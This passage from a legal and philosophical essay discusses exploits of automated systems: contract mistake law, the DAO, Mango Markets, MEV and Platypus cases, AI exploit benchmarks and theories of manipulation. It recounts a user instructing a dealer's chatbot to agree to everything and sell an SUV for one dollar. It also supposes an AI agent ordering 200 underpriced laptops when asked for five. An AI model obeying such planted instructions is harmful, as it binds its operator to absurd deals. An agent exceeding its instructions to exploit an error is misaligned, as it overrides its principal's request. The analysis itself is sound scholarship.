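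The Act's section on errors mainly protects people who make a mistake when dealing with a machine. Someone who orders 100 chairs instead of 10 can cancel if the website gave them no chance to correct the error. They must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. A company whose own machine makes the mistake has no matching right, except under a rule for parties who have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors.

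Such a company has to use the ordinary law of mistake, which is somewhat more generous in the US than in Singapore. American courts can undo a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind it, even one outside its terms, and the other party had reason to know of the mistake. This doesn't apply if the mistaken party had taken on the risk of that mistake.

### A car for one dollar

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, tried the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. Then he asked to buy a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The chatbot agreed, but the dealer did not sell him the car.

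Bakke would probably have lost in court. The price is a term of the contract, and he knew even better than the printer buyers that it was wrong, because he had told the chatbot how to answer. A judge might not need to apply the law of mistake, since no reasonable customer would think the reply was a serious offer.

The dealer would have a weaker case under article 8 alone, because it would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the chatbot's answer. It could plausibly have shown this in 2023, but the story spread widely, and a company that now lets a chatbot agree prices without any limit has good reason to expect something similar. The law of mistake, which article 8 leaves in place, does not generally require an error to be unforeseeable. It may therefore protect the owner of a chatbot known to be easy to trick better than article 8 does, even though article 8 was written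 for automated systems.

The result changes if the customer bargains normally. Suppose the chatbot takes 15 per cent off after the customer mentions a rival's quote, although the dealer's limit was 10. The customer cannot see this limit, and dealers do sometimes give such discounts, so the sale should stand. The dealer chose a chatbot that negotiates poorly and should bear the loss, as it would with a human salesperson.

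### A fallback price set in the hope of a glitch

A programmer might choose the same fallback price as Boonen but write in a note that it will make a fortune if the exchange ever breaks down. The majority's judgment contains two versions of its test, which could lead to different results here. The first depends on whether the programmer knew that only a mistaken party would accept the price, and the programmer could reply that a desperate buyer might accept it too. The second, a paragraph later, depends only on whether the programmer foresaw that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it, which the note would prove. The second, looser version is better because somebody could have an honest reason to pay almost any given price.

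Even on the looser version, the programmer might keep the money. The buyers would still be mistaken about the exchange rather than a term, so the common law would not help them. They would have to rely on equity, and the majority left open whether equity covers such mistakes. Singapore law therefore does not clearly prevent someone from setting this trap. Under Mance's test, a court would undo the trades. It probably would under Article 8 too, because the programmer was counting on buyers who did not expect to pay such a price.

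Without the note, it would be hard to prove what the programmer wanted. Boonen first used a very high fallback price, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10, a level he thought would not trigger an automatic halt in trading. The trial judge accepted that he had legitimate reasons. But a programmer hoping for a windfall would also want to avoid a halt, since it would stop the trade.

### An AI agent that notices what its principal does not

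Suppose a company asks its AI agent to buy five laptops. The agent finds a $1,400 model listed at $140, notes in its log that the seller has probably left out a zero, and orders 200. No employee reads the log until the seller complains.

If only the employees' knowledge counts, the company gets its laptops. Any business could then avoid the doctrine by letting software do the buying and never checking on it. Low and Mik, two legal scholars whom the *Quoine* majority quoted, thought that a rule with this effect "cannot be correct".

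The majority's solution does not work well here either. Nobody programmed the agent to respond to a missing zero in a particular way, and the developer of the underlying model has never heard of the seller. The majority stated its rule for deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. The rule would still cover a company that told its agent to look for pricing errors, because the company itself would intend to exploit them.

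If a human employee had bought the laptops, courts would normally treat the company as knowing what the employee learned on the job. It is less clear that courts can do the same when software makes the purchase. UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own, and it does not change the law of agency.

A court could ask what a reasonable buyer would have realised from the information an AI agent had when it placed the order, instead of deciding what the agent "knew". This approach resembles Mance's test and fits the wording of article 8. It also makes the agent's log less important, which helps because a cautious agent may record a suspicion about every bargain. If those suspicions counted as knowledge, sellers could cancel ordinary discounts, and companies would have a reason to stop their agents from keeping logs.

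The drawback of this standard is that a company whose agent overlooked the missing zero would have to give the laptops back, whereas the common law usually lets a human buyer who honestly overlooked it keep them. Courts could reduce this difference by also requiring evidence that the agent had responded to the error. They already infer what people knew from how they behaved, and could do the same with an agent. Here the company wanted five laptops, but the agent ordered 200 after seeing the price, which is better evidence than anything in its log.

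## Smart contracts and the claim that code is the only rule

The law of mistake treats a program as a tool for carrying out an agreement that exists apart from it, so a court can compare the two and correct the result. Many users of smart contracts reject this view. The program itself holds the assets, and its transfers are very hard to reverse, so some users conclude that no agreement exists apart from the program. They call this position "code is law". The law professor Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase in 1999, but he meant it as a warning. He argued that software controls what people do online as effectively as legislation does, so the public should care who writes it.

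DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes the current version as the theory that any activity on blockchain software is permissible if it follows the code. As a defence of exploiters, the argument has three premises:

1. People who put money into a smart contract choose a system whose published code settles every outcome.
2. They therefore agree to whatever the code permits.
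3. Someone who takes only what the code permits wrongs nobody.

Kennison made a similar argument about his bank's cash machine and lost. The argument is stronger for smart contracts because anyone can inspect a typical one before depositing money, and some projects have stated in writing that the code prevails. A bank's customers can't read the cash machine's program, and no bank tells them that the program is the entire agreement.

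### The DAO withdrawal and its reversal

The DAO was an investment fund without managers that ran on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is called ether. Investors sent it ether and received tokens that let them vote on what to finance. By May 2016 it had collected ether worth about $150 million. Under its terms, no description in words could add to or change what the code provided.

On 17 June 2016, someone began withdrawing ether from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contract, through a function meant for investors who wanted to leave. The contract paid out before it recorded the payment, so the same investor could collect the same share repeatedly. About 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, left the fund this way. An open letter soon appeared, supposedly from the person responsible, though nobody established who wrote it. The writer called the extra payments a feature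 of the code and threatened to sue anyone who took the ether back.

The code held the ether in a new contract for about a month before anyone could spend it. Ethereum's developers used the delay to write a version of the network's software that moved the ether to a refund contract, and on 20 July most of the people running the network switched to it. A minority kept the old version, which continues as a separate blockchain called Ethereum Classic, where the withdrawal was never reversed.

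The code permitted the reversal, although critics said it broke the promise on which the system rested. The network's software had always allowed its operators to adopt a new version. If "code is law" entitles a person to empty the fund, it also entitles the majority to take the money back. The threat to sue in the letter is also hard to reconcile with the argument, since someone who believed that code settles everything would not need a court.

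Such reversals are rare because they require most of a network to cooperate, but they still happen. DL News reports that Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain, changed its software to recover $9 million lost in an attack on the trading platform Balancer.

### How Eisenberg borrowed $110 million

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. Users deposited assets that others could borrow by putting up collateral, which the software valued at current market prices. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used this automatic valuation to take about $110 million.

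He opened two accounts and used one to sell the other a very large position in MNGO perpetuals, which are contracts that follow the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, and never expire. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges from which Mango took its prices. Because few people traded the token, its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour.

Suppose the first account had bought contracts on 400 million tokens at 4 cents each. At a price of 50 cents, it would show a gain of $184 million and the second account would show an equal loss, so Eisenberg would have gained nothing overall. But Mango's software counted the first account's gain as collateral, so he could borrow other users' deposits against it and abandon the second account. When the price of MNGO fell back, the collateral was nearly worthless and the deposits were gone.

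Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". He returned about $67 million under a deal in which Mango's token holders voted to promise not to pursue him. A company behind the platform later sued him anyway, saying he had forced the deal on people who were desperate to get their money back.

### Why the verdict against Eisenberg fell

In 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions for two unrelated reasons.

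The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because of venue. Prosecutors must bring a case in a district where at least part of the crime took place, but Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found too little to connect those crimes with the New York district where he was tried. The judge did not decide whether Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the ruling left the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute him again on those charges. "Code is law" would be a weak defence in a new trial, because Eisenberg pushed up the price on other exchanges, which Mango's code did not govern.

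Judge Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the prosecutors had not proved a false representation. They had argued that anyone who presses a button marked "borrow" implies that they will repay. Subramanian found no evidence that borrowing on Mango required repayment. The platform had no terms of service, and he thought the button could just as well have read "access collateral". The prosecutors had also argued that Eisenberg implied his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that Mango's software calculated its value independently, so Eisenberg had not stated anything untrue.

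WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a law firm's analysis, counts this decision among three recent ones that show the limits of arguing that a trader's conduct implied a false statement. Prosecutors commonly argue this when a trader has moved a market purely by trading, because they have no explicit false statement to cite.

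The prosecutors appealed, and in a filing of 22 December 2025 they accused Subramanian of ignoring evidence, including Mango's user guide, which said borrowers had to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also argued that Mango's algorithm was ordinary software, like the programs banks use to approve loans, and that the people in charge of it could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's withdrawals.

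The user guide is their best point, because it undermines the finding that there was nothing but the one word on the button. The judge's answer about collateral is also open to doubt. A bank's software might value houses by recent sales on the same street. A borrower could buy three neighbouring houses at ten times their worth, borrow heavily against a fourth, and disappear. The borrower would have told the bank nothing false, and the sales would be real, but few people would say that the bank had simply measured the value for itself.

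Even if Subramanian was right, his reasoning supports "code is law" less than its defenders suggest. He looked for a promise in words and found none, so a platform with clear terms of service might have won.

### The trap for the trading bots

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from three traders whose bots made money from other people's pending trades.

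Ethereum adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and most transactions are publicly visible while they wait to be added. Suppose a user offers up to $105 for a token that costs $100. A bot can buy the token first, which pushes the price up, let the user buy at nearly $105, and then immediately sell at a profit. Traders call profits from the order of transactions maximal extractable value, or MEV. According to DL News, the brothers' case was the first criminal prosecution to centre on MEV.

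Computers called validators add the blocks. Most of them use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets specialists assemble the block. The validator has to sign the block before seeing its contents, because otherwise it could rearrange the transactions and take the bots' profits. An intermediary called a relay keeps the contents secret until the validator signs.

DL News' *Court dispatch*, a report on a later hearing, sets out the prosecutors' account of what happened:

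1. The brothers set up more than a dozen validators and waited until the network selected one to add a block.
2. They proposed bait transactions that looked like purchases of rarely traded tokens. The bots bought about $25 million worth of those tokens, ready to resell them at a profit moments later.
3. The brothers' validator sent the relay an invalid signature, and because of a bug the relay revealed the block anyway.
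4. They replaced their purchase with a sale. The bots' money went to the brothers, and the bots were left with tokens that hardly anyone wanted.

### From mistrial to acquittal

At the trial in autumn 2025, the prosecution called this a bait and switch. Unchained's *mistrial declared after mev brothers accused of 25 million exploit* reports that the defence compared it to "stealing a base in baseball". On this view, both sides ran programs to outwit each other, and one side was better at it. The comparison assumes what the defence had to prove. Baseball's rules allow players to steal bases, and the dispute was over whether anything comparable allowed what the brothers did.

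The lawyers also disagreed over whether the brothers could be guilty without knowing that they were breaking the law. The prosecutors said they could. After three weeks of evidence and three days of deliberation, the jurors could not agree on a verdict. They told the judge, Jessica Clarke, that some of them had cried and many had not slept, and she declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, a commentary based on the transcript, argues that this was the right result because it was clear what the brothers did but much less clear whom, if anyone, they had defrauded.

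Three days later, prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says*, 2025). The brothers asked Clarke to acquit them herself. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, supported them in a proposed brief. The think tank Coin Center called the prosecution an attempt to impose an "alien code of conduct" on validators.

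At a hearing in early 2026, James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, argued that the bait transactions contained no promise about their order in the block. He added that Ethereum and MEV-Boost, like Mango, had no terms of service. The prosecutor, Danielle Kudla, answered that, according to its specifications, MEV-Boost was designed to stop validators from changing blocks, and that its makers had fixed the bug within 24 hours. The bots' owners had testified that they would never have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen.

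Clarke asked whether slashing, an automatic penalty that the brothers incurred for the invalid signature, worked like a rule. Looby said it was only a "disincentive". A validator's whole deposit was 32 ether, worth less than $60,000 at the time, so the penalty could never have outweighed a gain of $25 million. But a small fine can still mark something as forbidden, as parking fines do. The code deducts the money whether the deduction is a punishment or a price, and nothing in the code can show which it is. That depends on what people meant by the penalty, which is the kind of question that "code is law" was supposed to make unnecessary.

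On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers of wire fraud and the related charges. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found no evidence of a material misrepresentation. She added that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", as futures exchanges have against spoofing. She said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or whether they had committed some other crime.

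The brothers sent the relay false data. But *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the falsified fields had no effect on what the relay did. A false statement that changes nothing is not material, so it can't support a fraud conviction. Denmark's tax authority had a similar problem when it sued over false refund claims, because its system paid whenever the form was complete, whether or not the data was true.

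Defendants have fared worse in court when a smart contract acted on false data. Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, gave a cryptocurrency exchange's contract fake price data. The contract accepted the data, just as the relay had accepted the brothers' signature, and paid him about $9 million in fees he had not earned. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud over this and a second attack, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

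The brothers' acquittal is almost certainly final. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after the jury fails to agree, because a second trial would put the defendant in jeopardy twice. Prosecutors could appeal in Eisenberg's case because his jury had reached a verdict, which a higher court could restore without a new trial.

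### Whether it matters that the bots exploited others

Many people find it hard to sympathise with the three traders. Their bots made ordinary users pay more by trading ahead of them, and the brothers used a similar tactic against the bots.

This makes little difference in criminal law. Stealing from a thief is still theft, partly because anyone with a bad reputation would otherwise be unprotected. The bots' trading was also apparently lawful, which strengthens the case for ignoring it.

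It matters more to whether the traders have a moral complaint. Someone who defends front-running by saying the system allows it can hardly object when another person uses the system against them. The traders also had less claim to protection than Mango's depositors did, since they were professionals who looked for other people's weak spots and knew that others were looking for theirs. But being inconsistent doesn't mean they weren't wronged, and the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to a trader who never defended front-running that way.

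The brothers also cannot claim to have corrected an injustice, because they did not give the money to the users who had overpaid. The secrecy they broke protected more people than the bots' owners. Everyone who assembles blocks relies on validators not to read the contents early and rearrange them, and some of those people do not front-run anyone. The bots' record may reduce the sympathy their owners deserve, but it does not excuse the damage to a system that others depended on.

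### A French acquittal

A Paris court reached a similar result in December 2023. In February of that year, a man whom the French press called Mohammed M. had taken about $8.5 million from Platypus, a lending and exchange platform on the Avalanche blockchain. He put up collateral, borrowed against it, and used an emergency function to take the collateral back without repaying the loan. A mistake in his own program left most of the money where he could not reach it, and Platypus recovered some of it by exploiting that mistake.

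He told the court that he was an ethical hacker who had meant to return the money for a reward. The judges acquitted him and his brother, who had faced lesser charges. *Le Monde* reported that the court rejected the claims that using a publicly accessible contract was fraudulent access to a computer system and that using its functions amounted to the trickery French fraud law requires. Platypus could still sue for the money in civil court.

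The French judges had to consider hacking as well as fraud, so their decision addresses an issue that the two American ones don't. Their reasoning on hacking is close to that in *Van Buren*, where the question was whether access was open or blocked. Nobody had blocked Mohammed M. from using the emergency function, although its developers plainly never meant it to let borrowers keep both the loan and the collateral.

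### AI agents that find the flaws

Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers needed skill and preparation, and prosecutors said the brothers had planned for months. AI agents can now do much of this work cheaply.

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published results from SCONE-bench, a test of AI agents on 405 smart contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agents worked on simulated copies of the blockchains, so they took no real money. Together, ten models produced working exploits for 207 of the contracts, worth $550 million in simulated funds. The models' training data could have included some of the original attacks, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts people had exploited after March 2025. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, exploited 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million.

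The researchers also gave two of the models 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would have made a profit of only about $200. But no human expert chose the targets, and the cost of such searches was falling quickly.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published another test, EVMbench, which used about 120 flaws, mostly from professional audits. On tasks that required exploiting a flaw, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The agents were worse at finding every flaw in a contract or fixing a flaw without breaking something else. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

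The same agents can check a contract before anyone puts money into it, but the financial incentives favour attackers. The computer scientists Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou estimated in 2025 that, if one contract in a thousand has a flaw, searching becomes profitable for an attacker once an exploit is worth about $6,000. For someone who reports the flaw for a reward, the exploit would have to be worth about $60,000. This is because rewards are usually a fraction of the money at risk.

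Agents also make it harder to prove a crime that requires intent to defraud. Eisenberg knew what he was doing, but if someone tells an agent to look for profitable trades and it empties a lending contract, prosecutors may find that nobody planned it.

### The three premises after the cases

The first premise, that the code settles every outcome, is false of most systems that people use. Ethereum's operators reversed the DAO withdrawal, Mango's managers paused their platform, and its token holders negotiated to get money back. Mango's code also depended on prices from outside exchanges. A more careful premise is that the code settles the outcome unless the people who run the system agree to change it. That is often true, but an exploiter who relies on it has to accept that those people may take the money back.

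The second premise is wrong because agreeing to a procedure does not mean agreeing to everything it might produce. In chess it nearly does, because the rules are the whole point of the game, and a player who falls into an unforeseen trap has no complaint. But people deposited money in Mango to lend it and earn interest, and the code was a means to that. They could have read the code, but that proves little, since the professionals who wrote it missed the flaw too.

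This reply is weaker for some people now that AI can check contracts cheaply. A company that publishes a contract holding $50 million without spending a few dollars on an AI search for flaws has been careless, and a professional trader who uses the contract without checking it has perhaps accepted the risk. But being careless doesn't mean consenting to the loss, any more than leaving a bicycle unlocked means giving it away.

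None of the acquittals depends on the second premise either. Subramanian and Clarke found no false representation that could support a fraud conviction, and the Paris court found that the conduct did not fit the offences charged. None of them found that the people who lost money had agreed to lose it. The cases are therefore better evidence of gaps in the criminal law than of any right to exploit faulty code.

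The third premise would fail even if the first two were true, because participants can consent only for themselves. Anyone who bought MNGO on another exchange while Eisenberg was pushing up its price may have overpaid without ever having used Mango. The argument is strongest for a closed system of professionals who have explicitly said that the code is final and whose trades affect nobody else. The owners of the trading bots came closer to that than Mango's depositors did, but the ordinary users whose trades the bots were front-running had never agreed to take part.

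## Manipulation, deception and unfair advantage in ethics

Judge Clarke acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers without deciding whether they had acted morally, and the other acquittals also leave that question open. People who condemn an exploiter tend to accuse him of tricking the machine, manipulating it or taking unfair advantage of it. Someone can be guilty of one of these and innocent of the others.

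Suppose a bookseller prices every book by hand. One customer gets a discount by falsely claiming that a rival shop sells the same book for less. That is deception, because the bookseller now believes something false. Another customer comes in every day and sulks until the bookseller lowers the price. Many people would call this manipulation, although the bookseller has no false beliefs. A third customer sees that the bookseller, whose eyesight is failing, has marked a £40 book at £4, and pays £4 without mentioning the mistake. This customer has not deceived or pressured anyone, but may have taken unfair advantage.

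If a program sets the prices instead, it is less obvious who the victim of each wrong would be.

### Deception needs someone who believes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that someone come to hold the false belief. It doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. A homeowner who packs a suitcase in view of a thief, to make the thief think the house will be empty, deceives without speaking. A real purchase of shares can deceive in the same way if an onlooker infers demand that does not exist.

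Only something that can have beliefs can be deceived, and that may include dogs and infants. A program that adds one krone to its price after every trade has no beliefs about the share. AI agents are a harder case, because an agent can state its estimate of the market price and revise it in light of new evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to belief. The answer matters less here because the agent's principal, who bears the loss, certainly has beliefs.

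According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, nobody can knowingly lie to a robot, but people can lie to other people through a machine, for example by giving false answers to a bank's cash machine. This explanation works well if somebody at the bank will rely on the answers, but less well if nobody will ever read them, because a liar has to intend that someone believe the lie. If an owner automates everything, an exploiter may therefore have nobody to deceive. Denmark's tax authority had a similar problem in court.

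One reply is that the program's owner still has general beliefs, such as that most of the orders the program reads are genuine. Some philosophers count it as deception to make someone keep a false belief they would otherwise have given up. Mingran Wang wrote that the most important thing was to hide. If anyone at the firms that traded with him believed his orders were genuine, his efforts to hide helped preserve that belief, even if only programs were watching when he traded.

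Many philosophers add that deception must work through evidence. On this view, a fake history of English vampires can deceive a reader, but operating on the reader's brain to produce the same belief is not deception. A hidden instruction that an AI agent simply obeys is closer to the brain operation, so it may not deceive the agent at all, though that hardly makes it more acceptable.

### Three accounts of manipulation

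Manipulation is a way of influencing people that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers disagree about what else defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most of their answers into three accounts:

- **Bypassing reason.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily notice. This fits subliminal advertising, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss.
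- **Trickery.** In 1996 Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago gives Othello both false beliefs and baseless jealousy. Deception is one kind of trickery, but nagging again seems to be left out.
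- **Pressure.** Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that refusing a drug will upset him, so that an intimidated patient takes it. The doctor has neither convinced the patient nor left the patient without a choice. This account covers nagging but not Iago.

In 2025, Noggle tried to explain both trickery and pressure with a single theory, which he calls the Mistake Account. It holds that a manipulator gets someone to make a mistake. A tricked person mistakenly adopts a faulty belief or emotion, while a pressured person mistakenly gives in against their own better judgement. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way, and that the badness of a mistake explains why victims of manipulation feel violated.

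Noggle's Mistake Account does not easily fit Timber Hill's robot, which did exactly what its code required and had no better judgement to act against. Its repeated bad prices were mistakes only by the standards of Timber Hill, which wanted to make money. If anyone made a mistake in Noggle's sense, it was the people who wrote or approved the program, and they made it before the day traders arrived.

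Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation cannot be strictly defined but always involves operating a person like a mechanism. Other philosophers think this is what makes manipulation wrong. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", useful whether or not they are good reasons. This explains why it is disrespectful to manipulate a person but not a slot machine, which is a mechanism.

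Lawyers use the word "manipulation" differently when they discuss markets. The trader manipulates a price, as a pilot manipulates a plane's controls, and the victims are the people who rely on that price. The Norwegian judges could therefore find that the day traders had manipulated the market without deciding whether they had manipulated Timber Hill in the moral sense.

An example by the philosopher Joel Rudinow comes closer to Timber Hill's position. A man who wants a bed on a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. He manipulates the officer by changing the officer's beliefs, but manipulates the psychiatrist only by "gaming the system", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase. Timber Hill is more like the psychiatrist, since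 the day traders used a rule that bound the firm and did not need to change anyone's mind there. But Timber Hill has a weaker complaint than the psychiatrist, because it had chosen its own rule and could drop it at any time, while she could not change the hospital's.

### When an advantage is unfair

Philosophers usually use "exploitation" to mean something that is wrong by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Taking advantage can also be fair, as when a chess player attacks a weak defence.

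Alan Wertheimer proposed a test in which a fair price is what something would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side is under undue pressure or lacks information. A seller who demands $1,000 from a hiker dying of thirst for some water fails this test. Traders who buy shares from a robot at 100 kroner and sell them back minutes later at an average of 103.50, when nothing about the company has changed, would also fail it.

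Critics reply that the test is too strict, because information often takes work to get and people may charge for it, as universities do. The day traders learned how the robot behaved by watching it patiently. Pressure is not always unfair either. A person who left their lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller does nothing wrong by selling them one.

The sandwich example suggests that it matters how someone came to be vulnerable. Benjamin Ferguson points out that if others may never profit from people's bad choices, people have less reason to choose carefully. Robert Goodin disagrees and thinks we should protect vulnerable people however they became vulnerable. An intermediate view draws on Serena Olsaretti's distinction between being responsible for a choice and deserving every bad consequence that others attach to it. Someone who jumps into the sea for fun and then needs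 rescuing may owe the rescuer something, but not everything she owns. By the same reasoning, the owner of a poorly tested program should accept ordinary trading losses, but not necessarily a trade at 250 times the market price. This view seems the most plausible, although it does not specify where the limit is.

Much of the philosophical debate concerns deals that benefit both sides. The hiker would rather pay $1,000 than die, so the seller can argue that selling at that price is no worse than staying at home, which would have been allowed. People who exploit algorithms can rarely make this argument. Timber Hill and the casinos, for example, would have been better off if the exploiters had stayed at home.

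Ferguson adds that a person exploits another only if they gain unfairly and believe, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other side. A shopper who pays an absurdly low price, thinking it is a special offer, is therefore not an exploiter unless the pricing error is so obvious that they should have noticed it.

A pricing program has no money or interests of its own, so it cannot be a victim of unfair advantage either, but its principal can be, even if the principal believed nothing false and felt no pressure. Of the three accusations, unfair advantage therefore best fits someone who exploits a program with genuine actions.

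### The no-victim argument

Some people defend algorithm exploitation on the ground that it has no victim:

1. Only something with a mind can be a victim of manipulation.
2. A program has no mind.
3. Therefore, someone who plays on a program's weakness manipulates nobody.

The claim about minds is sound if "manipulation" means the moral wrong and not the pilot's handling of the controls, because all three accounts describe an effect on a person's reasoning, feelings or will.

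The claim that programs have no minds is true of Timber Hill's robot but less certain for AI agents, which respond to reasons, flattery and repeated requests in ways that resemble human responses. A defender could reply that this resemblance does not show that they have minds, but a defence that depends on an unsolved problem about machine minds is a poor justification for taking someone's money.

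The conclusion also doesn't follow from the two premises, which show only that the program is not a victim. The argument needs a further premise, that nobody else is a victim, and this is false in many cases. For example, a spoofer misleads people who read the order book, and a person who lies through a cash machine may be lying to the bank's staff.

In the Norwegian case the missing premise is more plausible, because nobody at Timber Hill was watching each trade and changing their mind. Massimo Renzo offers the best reply. He thinks a manipulator takes over someone's ability to act on reasons and turns it against them. Timber Hill had put its decisions about prices into a program, and the day traders turned those decisions against it. But a chess player who sets a trap also turns the opponent's decisions against them. Renzo's idea therefore shows that the day traders acted wrongly only if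 there is some further reason why a trap was out of place in that market.

An exploiter who manipulated nobody may still have wronged someone in another way. A burglar who picks a lock manipulates no mind but still wrongs the householder. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only when it violates some independent right, such as a right to property. If she is correct, the no-victim argument settles very little, because whether the exploiter did wrong depends on what they were entitled to take.

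### The fair-game argument

A better defence of exploiters does not depend on whether machines have minds:

1. The operator chose to deploy the system.
2. Anyone can observe how the system behaves.
3. People may respond as they like to behaviour that anyone can observe.
4. Someone who profits from the system's weakness is only responding to such behaviour.
5. Therefore, people may profit from the weakness.

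Timber Hill freely chose to deploy its robot, but choosing a system does not mean choosing its faults. People who made no such choice may also lose money. Quoine's software bought ether at the absurd price on behalf of two customers, who had not chosen the program that failed.

An algorithm's behaviour is open to public observation in some cases but not in others. The Norwegian robot's prices were public. The man who beat the slot machine in Donauwörth needed an illegal copy of its program, so he could not argue in his defence that anyone could have observed how it behaved. Even in the Norwegian case, nobody could see the traders' purpose. That would matter little in poker, where players expect one another to hide their plans, but it matters more when people outside the game rely on what they see.

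The claim that people may respond as they like to observable behaviour is too broad. Anyone can see that a man leaves his front door open every morning, but his neighbours may not take his television. A defender would have to limit the claim to responses that infringe nobody's rights, and the two sides disagree about whether the exploiter's response meets that condition.

The argument also blurs the difference between responding to a price and causing it, which the day traders did with their small purchases. They might answer that every trade moves the price a little, so nobody can avoid influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation has a good example against this kind of reply. Passengers on a crowded underground train cannot help bumping into each other, and Jones uses the crush to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Jones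 is not excused just because some bumping is unavoidable.

The comparison is imperfect, because Jones's rival has a right not to be pushed off a train, while nobody has a right to a stable share price. But it does show that people who set out to move a price need a better defence than the fact that all trades move prices.

The fair-game argument is therefore strongest for someone who only predicts what a program will do. Defenders of the argument who want it to cover people who provoke the program need to show that markets are a kind of game that allows such moves.

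### Whether business is a game

Albert Carr made the best-known case for this in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, by Lee, reproduces passages in which Carr compares business to poker. Poker players may bluff a friend out of a good hand, and nobody thinks less of them or of the game. Carr thought business was just as impersonal, so its ethics are "game ethics, different from the ethics of religion".

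Carr's defence of bluffing is persuasive for some bluffs. When a negotiator says "that is the highest I can go", experienced counterparties do not take it literally, and some philosophers doubt that the negotiator is even lying. But this defence depends on the other side knowing the convention. A bluff that would be harmless between two experienced negotiators may completely mislead a purchasing program whose designers did not allow for bluffing, because the program takes every stated limit at face value.

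Carr also moves too quickly from how business people behave to what is ethical for them to do. *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, a teaching outline, lists these as separate claims. Even if most successful firms bluff and honest firms fall behind, bluffing could still be wrong. Poker players have also agreed to play, whereas many people who buy, sell and save cannot realistically stay out of the market.

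Arthur Applbaum presses this objection in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), a book about lawyers, business managers and others who claim that their roles permit acts that would otherwise be wrong. The book begins with Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and then the Revolution that put the king to death. If holding an office were enough to justify Sanson's killings, it would justify them equally under both regimes, no matter whom he killed or why.

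Applbaum objects to game ethics because expecting something is different from consenting to it. People who buy a used car may expect the dealer to hide its defects, especially if every dealer does so, but that does not entitle the dealer to deceive them. The same goes for the owners of trading programs. Timber Hill surely expected clever traders to look for weaknesses in its robot. That expectation gave Timber Hill a reason to test the robot, but it doesn't prove that the company agreed to whatever the traders did.

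In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), Joseph Heath justifies competition differently, arguing that competitors do harm each other but that society tolerates this because other people benefit. If one runner trains for an extra hour, the rest have to do the same to keep up, and the most talented runner may still win. The extra work then gains the runners nothing, but the spectators see a better race. Steroids put the same pressure on rivals but damage the runners' health, so good rules allow training and forbid steroids.

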